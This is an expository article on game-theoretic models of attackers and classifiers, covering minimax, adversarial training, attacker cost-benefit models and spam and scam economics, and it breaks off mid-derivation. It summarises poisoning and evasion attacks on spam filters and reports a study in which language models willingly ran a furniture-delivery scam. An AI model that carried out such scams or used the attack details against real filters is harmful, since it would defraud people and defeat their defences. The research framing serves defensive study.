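# Attacker utility beyond classification error in games between attackers and learning systems

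## Attackers, classifiers and the zero-sum game over errors

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems that must work on inputs from people who want them to fail. Much of its theory is game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The defender picks a learning system, and the attacker picks what to feed it. Each player also needs a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that player prefers. In most models, the attacker's utility is the number of mistakes the system makes. Fraudsters, spammers and intruders mostly want something else, such as money or undetected access, and they spend resources to get it. Models that count only mistakes already produce many results, and what a richer utility function would change depends on those results.

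### Classifiers and the ways to attack them

The learning system is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes after training on labelled examples. Security classifiers often have just two classes. An intrusion detection system sorts network traffic into attacks and normal activity, and a spam filter does much the same for email. A false positive, or false alarm, is normal activity that the classifier flags as an attack. A false negative is an attack that it misses. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, describes the simplest case, in which the classifier computes one score per input and flags everything above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, so setting it well requires some judgment of how much harm each kind of error does.

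Here a denotes an attack, c denotes a classifier, and π(a) is the probability that the classifier detects attack a. The false-negative rate on that attack is then 1 − π(a).

Standard learning methods assume that training examples and later inputs come independently from the same distribution. An attacker who reacts to the classifier breaks this assumption. In an evasion attack, he changes his input to the trained classifier, for instance by rewording a spam message until it passes. In a poisoning attack, he tampers with the training data. Loiseau's examples of poisoning include two attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter that works on the words in a message. An attacker who fills 10% of the training set with mislabeled spam can get 90% of spam through to the user. An attacker who controls only 1% can fill his training messages with every word in the vocabulary, so that the filter blocks legitimate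 mail and the user switches it off. In a third example, a detector of network floods missed 3.67% of floods without poisoning. When attackers injected 10% extra traffic during training, it missed between 10% and 40%, depending on how much the attackers knew about the network.

These attackers have different aims. One wants spam delivered, while another causes false alarms only so that an annoyed user will turn the filter off. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An OECD summary of that taxonomy lists availability, integrity and privacy as the three properties an attacker may seek to violate. But these categories don't specify how much the attacker would give up for success, or which of two successes he would prefer. A game requires a utility function that expresses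 both as numbers.

### The vocabulary of games

The attacker's action is an attack a, and the defender's is a classifier c. Their utilities, U_A(a, c) and U_D(a, c), depend on both actions, which makes the situation a game.

A player may also choose at random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and players compare mixed strategies by expected utility. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected utility available against a particular strategy of the other side. When two strategies are best responses to each other, they form a Nash equilibrium. For a pair (a₀, c₀), either of which may be mixed, that means

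U_A(a₀, c₀) ≥ U_A(a, c₀) for every a, and U_D(a₀, c₀) ≥ U_D(a₀, c) for every c.

A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, so that U_D = −U_A. A single function u(a, c) = U_A(a, c) then describes the whole game: the attacker wants it high and the defender wants it low. A Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game also goes by the name of saddle point, because u is at a maximum there in the attacker's direction and at a minimum in the defender's:

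u(a, c₀) ≤ u(a₀, c₀) ≤ u(a₀, c) for every a and every c.

Nash equilibrium applies when players choose without seeing each other's choices. If the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker responds after seeing it, the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that police at Los Angeles airport used to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols, on the assumption that attackers would watch before acting. The paper uses strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which an attacker with several equally good responses picks the one that is best for the defender. The defender can generally bring this choice about anyway, by shifting her probabilities slightly so that the attacker strictly prefers it. Committing first can benefit the defender when the two sides' interests are not exact opposites, but it makes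 no difference in a zero-sum game if she can commit to a mixed strategy.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose the defender moves first and the attacker sees her choice. She picks the strategy whose worst outcome is least bad for her, and the attacker gets min_c max_a u(a, c). With the order reversed, the attacker gets max_a min_c u(a, c). The second number can never exceed the first, because for any attack a′ and classifier c′

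min_c u(a′, c) ≤ u(a′, c′) ≤ max_a u(a, c′),

and the inequality between the two ends survives when the attacker picks the best a′ on the left and the defender picks the best c′ on the right. Moving last never hurts.

In general it can help, and then the two numbers differ. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they are equal when each player has finitely many actions and may randomize among them. This result is the minimax theorem, and the common number is the value of the game, V.

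Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the players the same utilities, so neither player has reason to prefer one equilibrium to another. A player's worst-case strategy is the one that makes their lowest possible utility as high as it can be. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, prove that if the game has the same value whichever player moves first, any worst-case strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any worst-case strategy of the other. The defender can therefore choose her strategy without guessing which equilibrium the attacker expects.

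Equilibrium strategies are interchangeable for the same reason: if (a, c) and (a′, c′) are both equilibria, so are (a, c′) and (a′, c). Outside zero-sum games, this holds only in special cases, such as the security games that Korzhyk and colleagues study, in which the attacker picks one target from a set that the defender guards. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) point out in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* that if a learner and an attacker play strategies from different equilibria, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for both.

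The defender's equilibrium strategy also guarantees that the attacker gets at most V, whatever he does. She can announce its probabilities in advance, as long as she keeps the outcome of the draw secret. Korzhyk and colleagues note that in finite two-player zero-sum games, Nash equilibrium, both worst-case calculations and strong Stackelberg equilibrium all give the same answer, so the announcement neither helps nor harms her.

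### A game with two attacks

The smallest useful example has two attacks, A and B. The attacker uses one of them, the defender can check for only one, and each miss counts 1. The entries are the attacker's utility, and the defender's utility is the negative of each entry.

| | Defender checks for A | Defender checks for B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses A | 0 | 1 |
| Attacker uses B | 1 | 0 |

No cell is a saddle point, because in each one a player would do better by switching. The attacker scores 1 if he learns which check the defender has chosen, and 0 if the defender learns which attack he has chosen. With fixed choices, the outcome therefore depends on who moves first.

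Suppose the defender checks for A with probability q, so that π(A) = q and π(B) = 1 − q. Attack A then succeeds with probability 1 − q and attack B with probability q. An attacker who knows q chooses the attack more likely to succeed, so the defender minimizes that attack's chance of success by setting q = 1/2. If she sets q = 0.6, the attacker chooses B and succeeds 60% of the time.

The attacker's calculation works the same way. If he uses A with probability p, a defender who checks for A misses the attack with probability 1 − p, and one who checks for B misses it with probability p. The defender picks the check with the lower miss probability, so the attacker chooses p = 1/2, which makes that lower probability as high as possible. Both calculations give a miss probability of 1/2, which is the value of the game.

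Against a defender who mixes half and half, the attacker gets 1/2 from A, B or any mixture of them, so he has no reason to prefer one. He mixes evenly because any other p would give the defender a reason to shift her checks. In this solution, each player's probabilities leave the other indifferent. The split is even because the stakes are equal, and it would change if one attack were worth more to the attacker than the other.

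### The standard adversarial training objective

Most recent work on this game concerns adversarial examples, inputs with changes so small that a person hardly notices them but which make a neural network give the wrong answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the training objective that became standard:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

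Here θ stands for the parameters of the network, x for an input and y for its correct label. E is the average over the data, δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than some small ε. The loss L measures how badly the network does on the altered input. In the inner part, the attacker finds the allowed change to each input that raises the loss most. In the outer part, training finds the parameters that make the average of these worst losses as low as possible.

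In the notation of games, the classifier c is the network with parameters θ and the attack a is a rule that picks a change δ for every input. The objective then amounts to

U_A(a, c) = E [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ] and U_D(a, c) = −U_A(a, c).

The attacker's utility is the learner's loss alone, with no term for money, the risk of detection or the work of preparing the attack. It does include an implicit penalty for changing the input. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) write this penalty as a function that is zero for any change within distance ε and infinite for any larger one.

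*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) uses an even simpler payoff, giving the attacker +1 if the label changes and −1 if it does not.

In practice, Mądry and colleagues solve the inner problem by projected gradient descent. The method starts from a random point near the input and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moving the result back into S if it leaves. The network then trains on the altered inputs. The search finds a local maximum, which may not be the global one, but when they restarted it 100,000 times on single images, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks were more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 46% accurate on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

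Classification error cannot serve as L in gradient-based training because it jumps between 0 and 1. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, which is usually the cross-entropy (minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class). Whenever the network errs, that probability is at most 1/2 and the cross-entropy is at least 0.69, so the cross-entropy divided by 0.69 is never below the error. The defender can therefore limit the error by minimising the cross-entropy, but an attacker who maximises it may fail to cause an error. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an example. Suppose there are ten classes and two possible attacks. The first leaves the network with probability 0.11 on the correct class, 0.09 on one other and 0.10 on each of the rest.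 The second leaves 0.49 on the correct class and 0.51 on a wrong one. Only the second causes an error, but the cross-entropy is about 2.2 for the first and 0.7 for the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first. The simulated attacker in standard training is thus not quite an error-maximiser either, and a defence that holds against this attacker may be weaker than it looks.

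### Fixed models and the order of moves

Mądry and colleagues call their objective a saddle point problem, but strictly it is a min-max problem, in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds to the finished model. A saddle point exists only if reversing the order of moves gives the same value, which requires the game to satisfy further conditions.

A toy game shows the kind of conditions under which the order of moves doesn't matter. The attacker picks a number x and the learner a number y, both between 0 and 1, and the loss is (x − y)². If the learner moves first, her best choice is 1/2, the attacker picks either 0 or 1, and the loss is 1/4. If the attacker moves first with a fixed x, the learner copies it and the loss is 0. But if the attacker chooses 0 or 1 by a coin toss, the learner's best answer is again 1/2 and the loss is 1/4, so the order no longer matters. The learner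 never needs to randomise because her loss is convex in y, so playing the average of two choices is never worse than tossing a coin between them.

Meunier and colleagues prove a general version of this for classifiers. If the loss and the set of models are both convex, a defender with a fixed model does no worse by moving first than by moving second. This result covers very little of modern practice, because training a neural network is not a convex problem and, according to earlier proofs they cite, no convex loss is a good substitute for classification error under attack.

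Without convexity, the defender may need to randomise as well. In one example, half the inputs have label −1 and sit at position 0 on a line. The other half have label +1 and sit at −1 or +1 with equal probability. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, one that labels only points well to the left of 0 as +1 and another that does the same only for points well to the right. If the defender uses either classifier alone, the attacker can cause an error on every input by moving the positive inputs to 0 and the negative ones to the side which that classifier labels +1. The risk (the expected share of errors) is then 1.

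If the defender tosses a coin to choose between the two classifiers, the positive inputs are still misclassified, but the attacker has to guess whether to move the negative ones left or right, and he guesses wrong half the time. The risk falls to 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. This is the two-attack game played on half of the data. The attacker has to toss a coin too, because if he always moved the negative inputs to the right, the defender could switch to the first classifier and bring the risk down to 1/2. These numbers depend on the defender having only these two classifiers. A classifier that answered −1 to everything would have a risk of 1/2 against any attack.

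Meunier and colleagues prove that when both the attacker and the defender can randomise, the value of the game is the same whoever moves first, for any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition. The attacker always has an optimal strategy. The defender can get arbitrarily close to the value, and can reach it exactly in some cases, such as when she mixes over a finite set of classifiers. A defender who uses a single fixed model cannot get her risk below this value, and the lowest risk she can achieve may be higher.

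How often that happens is an open question. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) studies an attacker whose objective includes a penalty term. It finds no equilibrium in fixed strategies and shows that, for any fixed classifier, some mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. By contrast, Meunier and colleagues show that a fixed classifier can be optimal when the classes lie far enough apart. Pal and Vidal also find an equilibrium without randomization. In their game, the defender can also add a small shift to every input, and the boundary between the classes is a straight line near each data point. A one-step gradient attack is then a best response to any defence, and a single well-chosen shift is a best response to that attack.

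The practical gains from mixing have been modest so far. On CIFAR-10, the mixtures that Meunier and colleagues trained beat a single adversarially trained network by a little over 1%, but took four to twelve times as long to train. This helps explain why most people still train one model and let the attacker move last.

### Why error became the default

Worst-case classifiers are older than adversarial examples in neural networks. Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max form to the statistician Abraham Wald. Brückner and colleagues list several classifiers from the 2000s, beginning with the minimax probability machine of Lanckriet and colleagues (2002), which minimises the largest error probability consistent with the mean and covariance of each class. In later ones, the attacker can move training points within a box, delete features or transform them.

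In all of these, the defender needs to know nothing about the attacker except what he can do. A labelled dataset and a set S are enough, so the defender doesn't have to estimate what a stolen account sells for or how much a spammer minds losing a server.

The guarantee also covers attackers whose goal is not to cause errors. Let c₀ be the classifier that solves the min-max problem and let V be its worst-case loss. An attacker with any other utility function, such as one who wants money, must still choose an attack from the allowed set S, and by the definition of a maximum no attack in S gives the defender a loss greater than V. This argument doesn't need a saddle point. It needs only that the attacker stays inside S and that the defender has found the true maximum, which gradient methods do not guarantee.

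Convenience probably mattered as much as either. Both players can use the same loss function, and the software that computes its gradient with respect to the network's parameters can also compute it with respect to the input. Attacking the loss therefore takes only a few extra lines in an existing training program, while modeling the attacker's finances would require a separate research project.

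Brückner and colleagues accept the worst-case strategy when the two sides' costs are opposed, but call it overly pessimistic when they are not. In their example, an email provider wants to catch spam with almost no false positives, and a fraudster wants to profit from the account details that his messages bring in. The fraudster gains nothing when a legitimate message is lost. A provider that prepares for an attacker who does gain from such losses may block legitimate mail to stop messages that no fraudster would bother to send.

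## What goes into an attacker's utility function

A fraudster like the one in Brückner and colleagues' example profits only from the messages that get through, and he has to pay for the machines that send them. A count of classification errors includes neither the profit nor the expense. Modeling both takes three terms and one extra option, and most published models of attackers are variations on the resulting model.

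### Gain, detection cost and attack cost

Let G(a) be the attacker's gain if attack a succeeds. The defender detects the attack with probability π(a), so the attacker's expected gain is (1 − π(a))G(a). If G(a) = 1 for every attack, this is the false-negative rate, and the attacker maximises error, as in the standard models.

Detection can take away more than the gain. A spammer may lose the server he was sending from, and a fraudster may lose the bank account where he was collecting the money. Call this detection cost F(a). The attacker also spends an attack cost K(a) on preparing or altering the attack, whatever the classifier then does. Altogether,

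U_A(a, c) = (1 − π(a)) G(a) − π(a) F(a) − K(a).

The classifier c enters only through π(a). The attacker can also do nothing, which gives him 0, so he attacks only when some attack has positive utility. Rearranging the formula, that means

π(a) < (G(a) − K(a)) / (G(a) + F(a)).

Suppose a successful fraud brings in $100, preparing it costs $20, and detection costs a further $300. The expected profit falls to zero when the probability of detection is 80/400, so a detector that catches one such fraud in five is enough to deter it. For an attacker who only maximises errors, with a gain of 1 and no costs, the threshold is 1, so only certain detection deters him. A model that counts only errors therefore cannot show that a defence deters anyone.

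Success here means that the classifier misses the attack. The same formula applies to an attacker with another goal, such as slowing the system down, if success is redefined as achieving that goal.

Papers arrange these terms differently. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), the attacker keeps his reward even when the defender detects him, but pays a detection cost. This is the formula above with F equal to the detection cost minus the reward. The paper interprets the detection cost as the income an exposed attacker loses from future attacks, so one could estimate it. For example, if a fake account earns $50 a week and would have lasted another ten weeks, losing it costs the attacker $500.

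In *A Grid Based Adversarial Clustering Algorithm* (2018), an attack earns the maximum gain if it passes unaltered, and earns less the further the attacker moves it towards normal activity, down to 0. This reduction differs slightly from an attack cost. A spammer who tones down a sales pitch loses money from the weaker wording only if the message reaches somebody, but has to pay for the rewriting even if the filter blocks it.

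The attacker also pays some costs only once. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) separates these initial costs from ongoing ones, which grow with the number of attacks. An initial cost can decide whether the attacker starts, but once paid, it no longer affects which attack he prefers. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) uses a toy formula of this kind for software attacks: profit per exploit times the number of users affected, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers mostly leave small programs alone.

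### Spammers who pay by the word

An early model of spam filtering, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave both players utilities of this type. The attacker replaces each spam message x with an altered version a(x), and cannot touch legitimate mail. The filter c then labels the message + (spam) or − (legitimate). With y for the true class, the utilities are

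U_A(a, c) = Σ P(x, y) [ u_A(c(a(x)), y) − W(x, a(x)) ]

U_D(a, c) = Σ P(x, y) [ u_D(c(a(x)), y) − V(x) ].

The sums run over all messages and both classes, weighted by their probability P. W is the utility the attacker loses by turning x into a(x), and V is the utility the defender loses by measuring the features she uses. V is close to zero for email but can be large in counter-terrorism. The small u's are tables that give each player a value for every combination of label and true class. The attacker's value is positive when spam passes, negative or zero when the filter catches it, and zero for legitimate mail.

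Disguising a message that the filter would otherwise catch gains the attacker u_A(−, +) − u_A(+, +), before subtracting the utility he loses by changing the message. He looks for the disguise that gets past the filter with the smallest loss, and uses it only if that loss is less than the gain. Dalvi and colleagues study this search for naive Bayes, a filter that scores every word and flags messages whose total exceeds a threshold. Each change lowers the total by some amount and loses the attacker some utility, so choosing the changes is a version of the knapsack problem, which they solve with dynamic programming. They then build a second filter that anticipates these disguises.

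In the experiments the attacker got 20 for each spam message that passed and 0 for everything else. Changing a word cost him 1, so he could afford about 20 changes per message. The defender got 1 for each correct label, lost 1 for each missed spam message and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message she blocked. With the penalty at 10, the filters missed these numbers of messages out of 481:

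| What the spammer does | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the filter that anticipates him |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds words, at a price per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, at a price per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

False alarms also fell, from 2 to 0 in the case where the spammer added words. A spammer who disguises his messages rarely sends one that looks like ordinary spam, so the second filter can more readily classify such a message as legitimate.

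These conditions strongly favour the defender, because she builds her second filter using the spammer's exact utility function while he believes he still faces the first filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns in the word-adding version, the filter's utility kept jumping between two values. Words that the spammer added to look innocent became signs of spam, so he dropped them, and then they looked innocent again.

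Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, removed the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker sends test messages and sees which ones pass. He is looking for the minimal adversarial cost (MAC), the lowest cost of any message that the filter accepts:

MAC = min k(x) over all x that c labels harmless, with k(x) = Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|.

Here x* is the email that would sell the product best, and wᵢ is the cost of changing feature i. Removing the product's name would cost more than removing most other words. This attacker has no gain term and no option of not attacking, so he evades the filter whatever the cost and only tries to keep that cost low. The rule from Dalvi and colleagues adds both the gain and the option. A spammer who gains G from a delivered message will disguise it only if the MAC is below G, so a filter can deter him even if it is possible to evade.

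Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum-entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages and gave the attacker a list of 23,000 English words to add or remove. In the median successful run, the attacker got past the naive Bayes filter by changing 23 words and past the maximum-entropy filter by changing 10. The attacker's cost was within 17% of the lowest possible in more than half of the successful runs, and it was never more than 50% above it. The attacker needed a median of 261,000 test messages for the naive Bayes filter and 119,000 for the maximum-entropy filter. In 16% of all runs against the naive Bayes filter and 28% against the maximum-entropy filter, the attacker failed to find even a first word that made a difference. The model assigns no cost to test messages, which makes the attack look easier than it is.

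### Why only ratios matter

Doubling all of an attacker's utilities changes none of his choices, and neither does adding 5 to each. For any positive α and any β, the expected value of αU_A + β is α times the expected value of U_A, plus β, so the attack that was best before is still best. A spammer who gains 20 per delivered message and loses 1 per changed word makes the same choices as one who gains 2 and loses 0.10. Both value a delivered message at 20 changed words, and an observer can infer only this ratio from their choices.

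Modellers usually set the utility of not attacking to 0, which fixes the additive constant. Gain, detection cost and attack cost then affect the attacker's choices only through their ratios. For example, multiplying G, F and K by ten leaves the break-even threshold above unchanged. A modeller therefore needs to know how many failures the attacker would accept for one success, not the dollar amounts.

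The attacker's and defender's utilities have no common unit, so their sizes can't be meaningfully compared. In the spam experiments, a missed spam message adds 20 to the attacker's utility and subtracts 1 from the defender's, but this doesn't mean the attacker cares twenty times as much as the defender.

### Lookalikes

Four other quantities often stand in for attacker utility, and each gives different answers.

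A budget, such as the ε of adversarial training, limits the changes an attacker can make but assigns them no cost. An attacker who weighs costs makes no more changes than he needs, and is willing to make more when the gain is larger. If the gain in the spam experiments doubled to 40, the spammer would start changing up to 40 words, whereas a spammer with a budget of 20 words would still change at most 20. Work on tabular data, such as loan records, makes the same distinction between cost-bounded attackers, who all have the same budget, and utility-bounded attackers, whose costs cannot exceed what they would gain from the attack.

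The defender's table of penalties for errors reflects her own losses. When Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for blocking a legitimate email from 10 to 1,000, their second filter became more cautious, and the spam it missed in the word-adding version rose from 93 messages to 164. The spammer's utility function had not changed. The two sides can also value the same event very differently, as when a bank loses $1,000 through a stolen card that the thief sold for $20.

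Maximizing a surrogate loss can lead a simulated attacker away from inputs that the model misclassifies, as in Robey and colleagues' example. The size of the loss also has little to do with what a real attacker gains. Cross-entropy keeps rising as a network grows more confident in a wrong answer, but a spammer earns the same whether a message barely passes the filter or passes easily.

The closest relative is the wish for a favourable label in strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects change their own features to get a better result. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a Stackelberg game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f that either accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). A Contestant with features x can then move to x′, and ends up with

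f(x′) − cost(x, x′).

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected Contestant moves only if the cost is less than 2. The spammer follows the same rule, but a Contestant need not be malicious. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home. That number predicts success until parents start filling their attics with books to get their children admitted.

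Suppose that the children who do well are those from homes with more than 50 books, and that each extra book costs a family 0.05. A family will buy at most 39 books to get a child in. If the school requires 90 books, exactly the families that started with more than 50 will meet the requirement, and the school admits the right children. But a family that started with 60 books has to buy 30 it doesn't need. A defender is glad when an attacker wastes money, but here the money is wasted by applicants the school wanted to admit.

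Hardt and colleagues consider zero-sum models a poor fit for this reason, and cite the model of Dalvi and colleagues as an example. But the payoffs in that model aren't zero-sum, because blocking a legitimate email gives the defender a payoff of −10 or lower and the spammer a payoff of 0. Strategic classification can also cover spammers, and Hardt and colleagues tested their method on fake reviews from a Brazilian social network.

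They also give an efficient algorithm for costs like the price of books, where each position has its own cost regardless of how it was reached. For general cost functions, they prove that even approximating the Jury's best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a local optimum is also hard.

### Two attacks of unequal value

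In the earlier game, attacks A and B were each worth 1, and both players mixed evenly. Now suppose A is worth 3 to both players and B is still worth 1, so the game stays zero-sum. The entries again show the attacker's utility.

| | Defender checks for A | Defender checks for B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses A | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker uses B | 1 | 0 |

If the defender checks for A with probability q, attack A brings in 3(1 − q) on average and attack B brings in q. The attacker chooses whichever brings in more, so the defender does best by setting 3(1 − q) = q, which gives q = 3/4. Either attack then brings in 3/4 on average.

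If the attacker uses A with probability p, a defender who checks for A loses 1 − p on average, and one who checks for B loses 3p. The defender will choose the check with the smaller loss, so the attacker also makes the two losses equal. Setting 1 − p = 3p gives p = 1/4 and again a value of 3/4.

So the attacker uses the more valuable attack only a quarter of the time, because the defender guards against it more heavily. If he used A half the time, she would check for A every time, and he would average 1/2, all from the rounds in which he used B. He has to use A rarely enough that she still spends a quarter of her checks on B. In general, for gains G_A and G_B, the defender checks for A with probability G_A/(G_A + G_B), the attacker uses it with probability G_B/(G_A + G_B), and the value is G_A·G_B/(G_A + G_B). Even if A were worth 300, with B still worth 1, the attacker would get slightly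 less than 1, because the defender would nearly always check for A and he would nearly always use B.

This solution produces more errors than the old one. Attack A succeeds a quarter of the time and B three quarters of the time, so the share of attacks that succeed is 1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 5/8. A defender who checked for both attacks equally often would keep the error rate at 1/2, but the attacker would then always use A, and the defender would lose 3/2, twice the value of the game.

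If detection carries a penalty, the attacker may do best not to attack. Suppose he loses 2 whenever the defender checks for the attack he is using. Attack A then has an expected payoff of 3(1 − q) − 2q, which is zero or less when q is at least 0.6. Attack B has an expected payoff of q − 2(1 − q), which is zero or less when q is at most 2/3. If q is between 0.6 and 2/3, the attacker expects to gain nothing from either attack, even though the defender checks for only one at a time. A q that makes both attacks unprofitable exists whenever the penalty is at least √3, or about 1.73.

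### What spam earns

Real spam offers a test of whether attackers weigh their costs like this. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured spam's earnings by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam on its operators' orders. They ran eight machines that relayed these orders and changed the links in some of the messages, so that anyone who clicked arrived at a harmless copy of the advertised site. In one campaign, their machines relayed orders for almost 348 million emails advertising an online pharmacy over 26 days. Twenty-eight recipients tried to buy something, and their baskets totalled $2,731.88.

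That is one sale per 12.4 million messages and about $8 of revenue per million. A spammer working on commission would keep 40–50% of it. Hiring somebody to send the messages cost up to $80 per million at the time, or some $28,000 for the whole campaign, ten times what it took in. Kanich and colleagues infer that the operators of Storm were probably sending pharmacy spam on their own account, which made delivery nearly free. (They warn against applying the sales rate to other campaigns, and 28 is a small number.)

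Storm's operators made little effort to hide. Of the 40,864 machines that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist, and most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders. The operators kept using them even though many mail servers refused their messages. Stealthier methods were available, such as sending a few carefully written emails from each machine, but each message earned less than a thousandth of a cent, too little to cover the cost of much extra care.

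Evasion is profitable when the attacker pays for it once and benefits across millions of messages. At $80 per million, the 261,000 test messages in the median run against Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes filter would cost about $21.

Language models have made it much cheaper to write a convincing email tailored to one person. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one at $0.002 to $0.004. Even that price would have been ruinous for Storm's pharmacy, since it comes to at least $2,000 per million messages. At $100 a sale, the pharmacy would have needed at least one buyer per 50,000 recipients to cover the writing alone, about 250 times its rate. An attacker whose victims are worth thousands of dollars each can easily cover that cost.

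### Scams that most people see through

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that scammers who send emails about a fortune stuck in West Africa do not want to fool as many people as possible. If they did, they would surely claim to be from somewhere else, because almost everybody recognises these emails. Sending the first email takes almost no effort. Corresponding with those who reply takes much more, and many of them recognise the scam before they send any money.

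Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them, and K the cost of corresponding with somebody who never does. If the scammer takes on a share t of the payers and a share f of everybody else, his average return per person in the population is

d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·K.

Pursuing everyone (t = f = 1) is profitable only if d > K/(G + K). If 1% of people would pay, G must be more than 99 times K. Otherwise the scammer has to choose his targets, and he must be more selective when payers are rarer. Herley considers a case where G is nine times K and the scammer is fairly good at spotting payers. If 10% of people would pay, he does best by pursuing 82% of them and 18% of the others. If only 1% would pay, he should pursue 34% of them and 1.3% of the others. A tenfold drop in the number of payers therefore reduces the number he catches about 24-fold.

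An absurd scam email saves the scammer labour because only the most credulous people reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each victim is worth $2,000 and each exchange with someone who never pays costs $20 in labour. A plausible email draws 10,000 replies, 20 of them from people who will pay, and an absurd one draws 100 replies, 10 of them from people who will pay. The scammer gets twice as many victims with the plausible email but loses $159,600, whereas he makes $18,200 with the absurd one.

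Herley has no data on how often these emails succeed, and he is guessing that one person in 10,000 or fewer would fall for them. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* raises this objection and offers a more mundane explanation, that the Nigerian story may be the format novices use. Herley's arithmetic is sound wherever conversations take scammers a lot of effort, but it remains unproven that it explains the wording of actual emails.

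Scam conversations are no longer expensive. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), ten language models played the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which the buyer pays up to $70 for the delivery of free furniture that never arrives. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations. Because the same model also played the buyer, under instructions to want the furniture, the 61% success rate is evidence that the models were willing to run the scam but reveals little about how many people would fall for it. Generating both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation, though this leaves out the marketplace and payment accounts that a real scammer would need.

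In the invented example, the two emails earn the same when a fruitless correspondence costs about $2. At lower costs the plausible email earns more, and at 1.5 cents it makes nearly $40,000, compared with $20,000 for the absurd one. If Herley is right about why absurd emails exist, scammers who switch to language models should stop writing absurd emails.

Recent figures for the attacker's gain are much less reliable than those for the cost. US consumers reported $15.9 billion of fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. The agency's estimate for 2024, which adjusts for unreported losses, is as high as $195.9 billion. Both figures measure victims' losses, without subtracting what scammers pay for accounts and for people to move the money.

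*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026), which cites these figures, studies Herley's suggestion of giving the scammer more false leads. The defender runs AI agents that pose as victims. Wasting the scammer's time achieves little if his side of the conversation costs a cent, but the agents also try to get him to name the bank account where he wants the money, so that the bank can close it. Losing the account is a detection cost that remains even when conversation is cheap. In the paper's simulations, the scammer starts to lose money once agents make up 55–60% of the apparent victims he talks to.

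## When a profit-seeking attacker still leaves a saddle point

Only the attacker bears attack costs and only the defender bears false alarms, so their utilities are not exact opposites and the minimax theorem does not apply directly. Many of these general-sum games still have the same equilibria as some zero-sum game, and such games can be identified with a short calculation.

### The test

Look for a number λ above 0, a function f of the attack alone and a function g of the classifier alone, such that

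U_D(a, c) + λU_A(a, c) = f(a) + g(c) for every a and every c.

If they exist, the game is best-response equivalent to a zero-sum game, so the two games have the same Nash equilibria. To prove it, consider the zero-sum game that gives the defender −u(a, c) and the attacker

u(a, c) = λU_A(a, c) − g(c).

The attacker cannot influence g(c), and multiplying his utility by λ changes none of his choices, so he ranks his attacks the same way by u as by U_A, whatever the defender does. For the defender, rearranging the test gives −u(a, c) = U_D(a, c) − f(a). She cannot influence f(a), so whatever the attacker does, she ranks her classifiers the same way by −u as by U_D. The argument also covers mixed strategies, because they only average these quantities.

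The players can thus have any number of private concerns, as long as each depends on only one player's choice. The loss from false alarms depends on the classifier and on what normal users do, so it is part of g. Attack costs depend on the attack, so they are part of f.

Detection depends on both choices, and the test restricts what it may do. In the general formula, U_A(a, c) = (1 − π(a))G(a) − π(a)F(a) − K(a), detecting attack a takes G(a) + F(a) from the attacker. Suppose that a missed attack costs the defender L(a), that a detected one brings her M(a), perhaps by preventing later attacks, and that false alarms cost her B(c). Then

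U_D(a, c) = −(1 − π(a))L(a) + π(a)M(a) − B(c),

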